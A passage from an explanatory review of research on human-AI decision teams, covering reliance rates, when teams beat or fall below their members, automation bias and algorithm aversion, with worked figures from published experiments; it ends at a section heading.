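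Such a team's accuracy always falls between the accuracies of its two members or equals one of them. Synergy therefore requires RAIR and RSR to add up to more than 1, which means that the person accepts right advice more often than wrong advice. When the members differ in accuracy, a sum above 1 does not guarantee synergy. With RAIR and RSR both at 0.6, the sum was 1.2, but the team still did not beat its better member.

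In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The half who saw the AI's advice without an explanation had a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two rates add up to only 1.01. These participants switched in 30% of cases when right advice contradicted them and in 28% when wrong advice did, so they could barely tell right advice from wrong and mostly kept their own answers.

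Their accuracy supports this interpretation. They scored 55.5% alone, and the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Someone who followed 29% of contradicting advice at random would move 29% of the way from 55.5% to 50% and score 53.9%, which is what the participants scored with the AI's help.

The AI was right on 86% of reviews in general. If it had been that accurate in the experiment and people had treated its advice the same way, they would have scored about 64% by this calculation, 9 points above people working alone but 22 below the AI alone. The same behaviour would therefore look harmful in one experiment and helpful in another, even though people were no better at judging the advice.

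This also helps explain the two results from Cabrera, Perer and Hong. On hotel reviews, people who followed a random 78% of the advice that contradicted them would improve from 55% to 69%, so the result doesn't require any ability to judge the advice. The 90% on birds does require that ability, because following advice at random could only have lowered people's accuracy from 81% towards the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. These results fit that suggestion, but two tasks are not enough to establish it.

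Explanations can have an effect without helping people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the share of appropriate responses to advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The researchers warn against concluding that the explanations improved this ability, because the effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

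### Below both members

A team can do worse than both members only if RAIR and RSR add up to less than 1, which means the person accepts wrong advice more readily than right advice. This happens in the row of the table where the team scores 69. Even a sensible rule can lead a person to do this.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied members who are *calibrated*, meaning that when they are 80% sure of an answer, they are right 80% of the time. A natural rule for such a team is to adopt the answer of whichever member is more confident. The following invented example has 100 yes-or-no questions:

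| Questions | Person | AI | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Right, 80% sure | Right, 80% sure | Right |
| 10 | Right, 70% sure | Wrong, 80% sure | Wrong |
| 10 | Wrong, 80% sure | Right, 70% sure | Wrong |
| 40 | 70% sure, right on 25 | Same answers, 70% sure | Right on 25 |

Both members are perfectly calibrated. Each is 80% sure on 50 questions and right on 40 of them, and 70% sure on the other 50 and right on 35. Each alone scores 75, but the team scores 65 because it follows the more confident member, who is wrong every time they disagree. Calibration makes a member's confidence accurate on average, but not necessarily in the cases where the two disagree.

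Peng and colleagues proved that any fixed rule for turning the members' stated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate member, unless it essentially always defers to the same member. The result applies to averaging the probabilities and to majority voting. A rule can safely switch to a different member only when that member is completely certain, because a calibrated member who is certain is always right.

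The theorem does not establish how common such situations are. It also does not apply when the members' errors are known to be independent, or when the team has learned from past cases which member to trust on which kind of question. In practice, it implies that a person needs some record of how the AI performs when the two disagree, because a confidence score alone cannot provide that information.

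### Where the formula can go wrong

The accuracy formula assumes that people never abandon an answer the AI agrees with. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested several simulated AIs under a human-first protocol, on questions with two possible answers. Participants abandoned a shared answer in about 1% of all decisions, or about 1.5% of those in which they and the AI agreed. That would be roughly one change in the 100-case example, so the assumption is reasonable for most purposes, but not when the team's accuracy is within a percentage point of its better member's.

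The formula also assumes that the team never finds the right answer when both members are wrong. But when a question has more than two possible answers, two different wrong answers might lead the team to a third, correct one. If the team that scored 78 solved 3 of the 10 cases that neither member could solve alone, it would score 81, above its better member instead of below.

Teams can beat both members more easily when the task is to estimate a number. If a person values a house too low and the AI values it too high, a price in between can be closer to the true value than either estimate. In the house-price experiment, the teams' estimates were on average more accurate than either member's for three of the 15 houses.

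The formula does not always reproduce a published result, even with published rates. Participants in the hotel-review experiment who saw explanations had a RAIR of 0.39 and an RSR of 0.69. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, the formula gives a gain of about 0.7 points, but Schemmer and colleagues measured 2.45. The participants may have changed some answers that the AI had confirmed. Averaging the rates person by person could also distort the calculation, since some people had more opportunities to switch than others.

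Finally, the formula uses the person's initial decisions to measure how well they would do alone, but people might try less hard when they know that advice is coming. Suppose a person could score 80 alone but scores only 76 before the advice, the AI scores 70, and the team scores 78. The formula would give a synergy of 2 points, even though the team scored 2 points less than the person could have scored alone.

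Grgić-Hlača and colleagues checked for this by comparing the initial decisions with those of a separate group who received no advice. They found no significant difference on any of their three tasks. This is reassuring for a session of about 20 minutes with online participants who earned a bonus for some answers, but it is weaker evidence about professionals who use the same system every day for years.

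### Whether it helps if the AI makes different mistakes

If a person and an AI make exactly the same mistakes, *a* and *h* are zero and the team has nothing to gain by choosing between them. Suppose the AI's mistakes move to other cases while both members' accuracy stays the same. For each percentage point by which *a* and *h* both grow, *b* and the share of cases where neither is right each shrink by a point. The team's best possible result, *b* + *a* + *h*, therefore rises by a point, while its worst possible result, *b*, falls by a point.

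If reliance rates stay fixed, the team's accuracy changes by RAIR + RSR - 1 for each such point. More difference therefore helps people who can tell right advice from wrong, has no effect on people who follow advice at random, and harms people who find wrong advice more convincing than right advice.

The rates are not fixed, however. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues first had 305 people judge 50 cases on one of three tasks: whether a defendant would reoffend, whether someone wanted a second date, or whether a person in a photograph was over 21. They then built three kinds of simulated AI with equal accuracy. The *human-like* AI made its mistakes on cases most people got wrong, the *unlike* AI on cases most people got right, and the third kind at random. Another 596 people answered questions with one of these AIs.

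When the AI's advice contradicted their own judgment, people adopted it 43% of the time if the AI was human-like but only 26% of the time if it was not. The AI that was unlike humans still changed more decisions overall, 15% against 11%, because it contradicted people more than twice as often. It also improved accuracy slightly more, although this difference was only borderline significant. However, teams with this AI remained further below the best performance they could have reached.

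Hemmer and colleagues found a much larger benefit when they tested capability asymmetry. They had 144 people classify 15 distorted images with the help of one of two AIs. Each AI alone misclassified 4 of the 15 images (27%), but the researchers had trained one of them, the complementary AI, to do well on images that people find difficult. Teams with the standard AI misclassified 25% of images, and teams with the complementary AI misclassified 15%.

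The published results of both studies allow estimates of RAIR and RSR. The estimates for Grgić-Hlača and colleagues come from their regression model. The estimates for Hemmer and colleagues assume that people rarely changed an answer that matched the AI's and rarely reached a right answer that neither they nor the AI had first given.

| Study and AI | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, human-like | 0.47 | 0.66 | 1.13 |
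| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, random mistakes | 0.37 | 0.79 | 1.16 |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, unlike | 0.36 | 0.88 | 1.24 |
| Hemmer and colleagues, standard | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1.40 |
| Hemmer and colleagues, complementary | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.53 |

In both studies, people working with the less human-like AI kept more of their own right answers (relative self-reliance, RSR) but accepted less of its right advice (relative AI reliance, RAIR). Hemmer and colleagues emphasise that the share of inherent potential realised rose from 58% to 89%. When the AI is the better member, that share equals RSR, so it does not reflect the drop in RAIR from about 0.82 to 0.64.

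Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no evidence that similarity affects how well people tell good advice from bad. Their estimates leave some doubt, because the sum is highest for the unlike AI. That may be because an unlike AI makes its mistakes on questions that people find easy, where a wrong answer is easier to reject, rather than because people judged its advice more skilfully.

The sums also help to explain why difference raised accuracy so much more with images. At a sum of about 1.5, each extra point of difference adds half a point of accuracy, compared with an eighth to a quarter of a point at the sums in the other study. A person who recognises the dog in a distorted picture can be confident that the AI's "cat" is wrong, but no one can check in the same way whether a defendant will reoffend.

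Both studies held the AI's accuracy constant, but a developer may have to give up some accuracy to get an AI that makes mistakes that differ from people's. On the full set of test images, Hemmer and colleagues' complementary AI was wrong 34% of the time and the standard one 27%. They chose the 15 images in the experiment so that the two would be equally accurate. The experiment therefore shows the value of different mistakes at equal accuracy, but does not show how much of the ten-point improvement would remain on a typical set of images.

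People are poor judges of which AI would help them more. Participants in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues rated the human-like AI as more useful and more accurate than the other AI, even though the two were equally accurate and the other AI improved their decisions slightly more. If a hospital let its doctors choose between two equally accurate systems, they might pick the one that mostly repeats their own mistakes.

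## Automation bias, or accepting wrong advice

When people give up right answers for wrong advice, their relative self-reliance falls. Researchers usually attribute this to automation bias, but the term is older than the rates of reliance and covers more than changed answers. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues developed it in the 1990s while studying how pilots use automated cockpit systems. As Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Mosier and colleagues defined it as the errors people make when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". These errors are of two kinds:

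- **Commission errors:** the person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it.
- **Omission errors:** the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Mosier and colleagues observed commission errors in a simulated engine fire in 1992. An automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. A pilot makes an omission error by, for example, not noticing that an aircraft on autopilot has drifted from its planned altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

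In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in one experiment. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

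| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a right instruction from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is calculated from the other figures in its column. On the 12 events where the aid failed, students without it made almost no mistakes, while students with it made more than six. The students with the aid still did better overall, because it helped them respond correctly to about 11 more of the other 88 events. Automation bias can therefore be strong even when the automation improves overall performance.

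### Why pattern 100 records only commission errors

In pattern 100, a person abandons a correct initial decision after receiving wrong advice. An omission error doesn't fit this pattern because the machine gives no advice, and the person may never have examined the case closely enough to make an initial decision. A human-first protocol can prevent omission errors because the person must look at every case before learning whether the machine has flagged anything.

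Researchers can treat the absence of an alert as advice, for instance by counting an unmarked X-ray as the answer "no fracture". If a radiologist notes a fracture and then deletes the note because the software marked none, the case follows pattern 100. But this radiologist saw the fracture and then accepted a wrong answer, so the mistake is closer to a commission error. A radiologist who never looks for the fracture because the software marked none makes no initial note of it.

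Omission errors are also easy to miss when the reference answers are faulty. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes how, if the reference answers contain the same misses as the AI, a person counts as right for overlooking what the AI missed and as wrong for finding it.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system too little. It can go unnoticed for years if the system works, whereas a commission error can happen only when the system is wrong. Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably, but in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) treat complacency as one of several causes of commission errors. A person may not check the advice fully, may check it but discount the evidence against it, or may look at that evidence without taking it in.

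Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of a diagnostic aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of these commission errors came from complacency, as the participants who made them had not checked the diagnosis properly. Among participants who had checked everything necessary, only a minority followed the wrong diagnosis.

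Jovchevski and colleagues similarly distinguish *weak* automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting readily available evidence, from *strong* automation bias, in which they know of evidence against its advice and follow it anyway. Their example of the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. The change made 29 estimates better and 38 worse, which gives a dominance orientation of -0.13. Time pressure made the errors from harmful changes larger, but did not make such changes more frequent.

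### Mental shortcuts

Mosier and Skitka attribute automation bias to people avoiding mental effort where they can, since accepting a machine's answer is easier than working one out. If so, people should accept more wrong advice when rejecting it takes more work.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers who checked greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had planted the errors, modelling them on mistakes that language models make in this task. They scored only the last seven tables, where four of the suggested values were wrong.

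Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. As Beck and colleagues expected, these workers rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more of the wrong ones. But they also rejected fewer correct values by mistake. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but did not differ when the researchers controlled for other factors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment for the increase in uncorrected errors but omits the accuracy result.

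A second shortcut would be to judge the AI by first impressions. Beck and colleagues gave half of the workers three correct suggestions at the start and the other half three wrong ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how workers treated the remaining seven suggestions. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference either.

The type of error the AI made mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to catch. Many workers probably accepted errors of this last type because they didn't know the rules well enough. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the accepted errors were due to automation bias.

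### Belief in the machine's superiority

People may also follow wrong advice because they think the machine is more likely to be right. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

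The sceptics might not be more accurate with a better AI. They also rejected more correct values, which did little harm to their accuracy in a test where most suggestions were wrong. If a sceptic rejected an extra 10% of all suggestions, right and wrong alike, accuracy would rise by 1.4 percentage points when four in seven suggestions are wrong, but fall by 8 points when the AI is right 90% of the time.

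Klingbeil and colleagues tested belief in AI more directly by changing only the label on the advice. Their 319 participants played a game in which they decided whether to cooperate with a partner whose past choices they could see. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect on this group.

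However, people can show automation bias without believing that the machine is superior. Skitka's students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they thought it was wrong about 18% of the time, when the true rate was 6%. In later work, Skitka and colleagues suggested that beliefs about the machine matter most when the contradicting information is in plain view. When people have to look for that information, as the students did while busy with the joystick, attention and effort matter more.

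### Reduced effort

The better an AI is, the less a person gains by checking it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the consequences in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, which he published as a working paper in 2022. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, summarises the experiment. Each recruiter assessed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. Some worked without AI. The others had an AI that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate, and they knew which kind they had.

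Recruiters with the 75% AI made better decisions than those with the 85% AI. They spent more time on each application and were less likely to select the AI's candidate automatically. Because Dell'Acqua assigned the AIs at random, differences between the recruiters are unlikely to explain this. The loss of attention with the better AI outweighed its 10-point advantage. The effect may depend on recruiters knowing the AI's quality from the start, since people who have to discover it might stay alert for longer.

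People also put in less effort when they have no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, while all four that found no automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong advice on easy identification tasks less often than the general public (8% against 18%).

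But expertise and a familiar task do not always protect people from accepting wrong advice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of these, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were right in 80% of cases when the AI was right and in 20% when it was wrong. For highly experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The gap between the figures in each pair overstates the harm from wrong advice, because right advice probably raised the higher figure. Even so, the highly experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

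### Shifted responsibility

People may feel less need to check a decision they think of as partly the AI's. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied this and the effect of explanations. Two hundred online participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data so that the AI was right only half the time.

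After receiving the AI's advice, participants changed an average of 0.6 answers from wrong to right and 1.0 from right to wrong, which gives a dominance orientation of about -0.25. After the task, they rated how transparent, competent and responsible for the outcome the AI was. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to harmful switches (changes from right to wrong). Each figure in the table is the difference in harmful switches, in standard deviations, associated with perceived transparency one standard deviation higher.

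| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | -0.26 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through more responsibility attributed to the AI | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

Overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches. They tended to trust the AI more and to hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. With trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. The researchers conclude that transparency can increase automation bias.

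The evidence for this causal chain is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomised only whether participants saw explanations, and they measured transparency, trust and responsibility afterwards. Someone who had followed the AI several times might call it competent and responsible to justify having done so. The explanations had little measurable effect on behaviour. Their correlation with harmful switches was 0.105, or about 0.3 more harmful switches in 12 decisions, which is not statistically significant with 200 participants.

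Matschak and colleagues also stress that neither trust nor responsibility significantly predicted helpful switches. Yet the total association between transparency and helpful switches was also 0.17. People who found the AI transparent made more helpful and more harmful switches. This looks more like a general willingness to follow the AI than a particular tendency to accept wrong advice.

Kupfer and colleagues ran a better test by manipulating responsibility directly, in an experiment where 93 participants selected job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Stressing participants' responsibility for the decision did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks support as a remedy, but one experiment of this size could easily have missed a modest effect.

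### Whether explanations reduce automation bias

Experiments have cast doubt on each step of the argument for having an AI explain its advice. The argument is that people follow wrong advice because they cannot see how the AI arrived at it, and that if the AI gave its reasons, people would study them, notice when they were bad and reject the advice.

People often accept wrong advice for reasons other than a lack of insight into the AI. Skitka's students could have avoided every commission error by checking a gauge or the map, without knowing how the aid worked. An explanation of the aid's reasoning would have given them more to read when they were already too busy to check the gauges.

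People may not study the explanations an AI gives. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Cecil and colleagues in which complex explanations increased mental load and made the information harder to process. Simpler explanations may not solve the problem, because Jacobs and colleagues found that explanations with little information were especially misleading when the AI was wrong.

Even people who read an explanation may not recognise a bad one. The cardiologists in Siena rated faulty explanations about as highly as sound ones. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave some of their 92 radiologists heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a mammogram that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Naiseh and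 colleagues compared four types of explanation for chemotherapy prescriptions, and none made participants significantly better at detecting wrong recommendations.

Finally, the argument assumes that explanations do not make wrong advice more persuasive. Vered and colleagues found that people can take an explanation as a sign that the AI is trustworthy, regardless of the explanation's content. Matschak and colleagues collected ratings that are consistent with this finding but cannot establish causation.

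Explanations can still help when they make it easier to check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this on 731 people who solved mazes with AI advice, and found that explanations reduced overreliance under certain conditions. They argue that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit, so an explanation is most useful when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow. A line drawn through a maze lets anyone see whether the route crosses a wall, whereas a list of the features that influenced a price estimate doesn't let them check the price.

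Making people think before they see or accept an AI's advice can reduce automation bias more than giving them a simple explanation with it. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 participants who chose substitute ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it and some had to request it. These participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who got the recommendation with a simple explanation. However, they liked the systems less, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort.

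Romeo and Conti conclude from such results that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias, and that designers should encourage people to check the advice. The evidence points in that direction, but their review does not combine the studies into an average effect. It also includes only studies of automation bias or overreliance, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

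Three studies in the review found no automation bias. In the largest, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to make decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants followed algorithmic advice mainly when it matched their stereotypes about ethnic minorities. Selten and colleagues found that police officers preferred recommendations that agreed with their own judgment. People who accept advice for this reason can make serious mistakes without showing pattern 100, because the advice confirms a wrong answer they already had.

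### Whether warnings reduce automation bias

A warning is easier to provide than an explanation and doesn't require people to understand the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. They saw an AI's answer alongside each of the first 60 images. The AI was wrong on 10 of these, all with the same 60-to-40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified another 25 images without the AI.

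In the first experiment, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI's help. The table shows error rates on the type of image that the AI got wrong.

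| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2: warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasising an AI's error rate is better than emphasising its accuracy. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was in that direction but was not significant. Only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group that was told nothing, and only in the second half of the images with AI advice.

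The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Since the procedures were nearly identical, the best estimate of the warning's effect probably lies between the two results. After the AI was switched off in the third experiment, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI's help, but warned participants did not. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias. This is only weak support, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

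The comparison with people who never had the AI's help gives the clearest evidence of automation bias. They got only 4% of these images wrong, while participants with the AI got about a third wrong. Over all 60 images, unaided people made about 2 errors, people with the AI about 4, and the AI 10. The team therefore did worse than its better member, the person alone.

Unwarned participants also kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was removed, in 24% of cases compared with 6% for people who had never seen its advice. Pattern 100 cannot capture this lasting effect, because a later decision made without AI advice has nothing to record as the second digit. If a hospital tested its doctors' unaided skill only after they had used a biased AI, it could mistake the AI's bias for the doctors' own.

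### When following wrong advice is a bias

Following wrong advice can be a reasonable decision. On the invented heart traces, always adopting the AI's diagnosis makes 15 right answers wrong but corrects 25 wrong ones, so it is the best policy for a reader who cannot tell right advice from wrong. Calling the 15 new mistakes a bias would blame the reader for not recognizing the wrong advice, which nobody in that position could have done.

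Jovchevski and colleagues speak of automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the advice, meaning information that someone with the expertise the job requires could recognise as contradicting the machine. Evidence in the system that would take an unreasonable effort to find does not count. They also exclude mistakes made when an impossible workload prevented the person from checking.

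This condition fits Skitka's students, who had accurate gauges in front of them, and Vicente and Matute's participants, who could count cells. It is harder to apply to the people who judged car prices. They rated the task as difficult (5.8 on a 7-point scale) and received no feedback that could have shown them the AI was wrong half the time. Some of their harmful switches may have been reasonable deference to a source they had no particular reason to doubt.

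The pathologists' 38 harmful changes raise the same problem, because an expert who was unsure of an estimate might reasonably have trusted the AI more. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is miscalibrated when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however confident the person feels. Their example is a loan officer who is unsure of their own favourable assessment of an applicant with an irregular income. The officer knows that the AI's training data contain too few such applicants, but defers to its high-risk rating because it has usually been right. This deference is biased because the officer knows that the AI's general record is a poor guide to this kind of case.

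The loan officer's case is convincing, but the pathologists' results do not show that they trusted the AI too much. A split of 38 harmful changes to 29 helpful ones could easily arise by chance if following the AI was as likely to help as to hurt. Researchers would also need to know how often the AI was right when it contradicted the pathologists, and what the pathologists could have known about that.

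The time needed for checking matters too. If each check takes five minutes and catches any error present, a person checking an AI that is right 75% of the time spends an average of 20 minutes for each error found. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, finding one error takes more than eight hours on average. Someone sorting holiday photographs would be sensible to stop checking long before an AI became that accurate, but a radiologist looking for cancer might not be.

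## Algorithm aversion, or rejecting correct advice

A person who keeps a wrong answer when the AI is right follows pattern 010. Each such case lowers relative AI reliance, and enough of them make the team perform worse than an AI that is better than the person. Researchers often attribute these rejections to algorithm aversion, although the experiments that made the term well known asked people to choose a forecaster in advance and so do not show why someone rejects a particular piece of advice.

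### Losing confidence in a better forecaster

A long line of research has found that simple statistical formulas forecast better than people. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour and put the formulas' average advantage at 10%. But people often preferred human forecasters. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) suspected that people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

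In the first of their five experiments, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer. They forecast how past students had ranked among their classmates, using eight facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. One group first saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results, another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

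Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, and they had less confidence in it (2.5 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.2). Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger on average than the model's, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves or their willingness to choose their own forecasts.

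The effect also appeared when participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, a task on which people's average error was nearly twice the model's. It appeared again when participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so attachment to one's own judgment cannot fully explain it.

Across the five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, 741 people saw forecasts from both the model and a human, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Those who saw the model do better were still less likely to choose it than participants who had not seen its forecasts. The difference was significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

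Part of the lost confidence was reasonable. In the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states at exactly the right rank, but it placed only 6 correctly. People who had seen the model's forecasts lowered their estimate to about 15, which was still far too high. Their mistake was to choose the human, who was the worse forecaster. Even among people who were equally confident in the model and the human, most chose the human.

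In the largest experiment, some participants thought the model would make perfect forecasts more often than they would. Of these, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55% chose it if they had. Seeing its mistakes made them less willing to use it, but most still did.

### A preference for algorithmic advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. Participants made an estimate, saw advice and then made a second estimate. Everyone working on the same question received the same number as advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates.

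The researchers measured the *weight on advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

**Weight on advice = (final estimate - initial estimate) / (advice - initial estimate)**

If someone first guesses that a man weighs 183 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163 and settles on 173, their weight on advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if they ignored the advice and stayed at 183.

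| Task | Participants | Weight on an algorithm's advice | Weight on people's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

These results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give 0.14 more weight to people's advice than to the algorithm's.

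People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm combined the estimates of 314 people, while the human adviser was one person drawn at random from the same 314. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved their own estimates all the way to the algorithm's and halfway to the single person's. They moved 34% of the way to the algorithm's estimate and 24% of the way to the person's, so they underused both, and the algorithm's by a wider margin.

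### Why the results differ

Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues never learned how accurate the algorithm was. Before seeing any forecasts, participants in the 2015 experiments also preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. Logg and colleagues therefore consider the two sets of results compatible, and object to other researchers citing the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

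People's opinion of their own judgment also affects whether they choose an algorithm. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who saw no earlier forecasts. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in their own estimate than in a stranger's. The 22-point difference therefore seems to reflect people's opinion of themselves more than their opinion of the algorithm.

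A doctor who uses an AI every day compares it with their own judgment and sees some of its mistakes, both of which make algorithm aversion more likely. But unlike the participants in the first 2015 experiment, who had to hand over all ten forecasts or none, the doctor can accept the advice on one patient and reject it on the next.

Control of this kind seems to make people more willing to use algorithms. In three experiments reported in *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025), 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic decisions. Their choices depended on how much control each option left them and how much benefit it offered, and the relative importance of the two varied with the kind of decision. The experiments gave little evidence that people reject algorithms by default. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) also lists the wish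 for control among the causes of aversion, along with moral or emotional qualms and different reactions to human and algorithmic failure.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* summarises a later explanation by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti. They suggest that people accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, and so prefer human forecasts, which vary more. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 4 units, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 otherwise. The person's average error is 5, so the algorithm is better on average, but someone who cares mainly about exact answers has a reason to choose the person. This can't be the main explanation for the airline results, because in the largest experiment every group thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast.

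People's stated views of algorithms are also a poor guide to how they use advice. Schaap and Bosse cite a study by Himmelstein and Budescu in which a preference for human advice did not predict whether people used it. They also cite Zhang and Gosline's study of persuasive writing by generative AI, whose title describes the result as "human favoritism, not AI aversion". The two differ because a person can think especially well of human work without thinking badly of a machine's.

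### Why pattern 010 does not prove aversion

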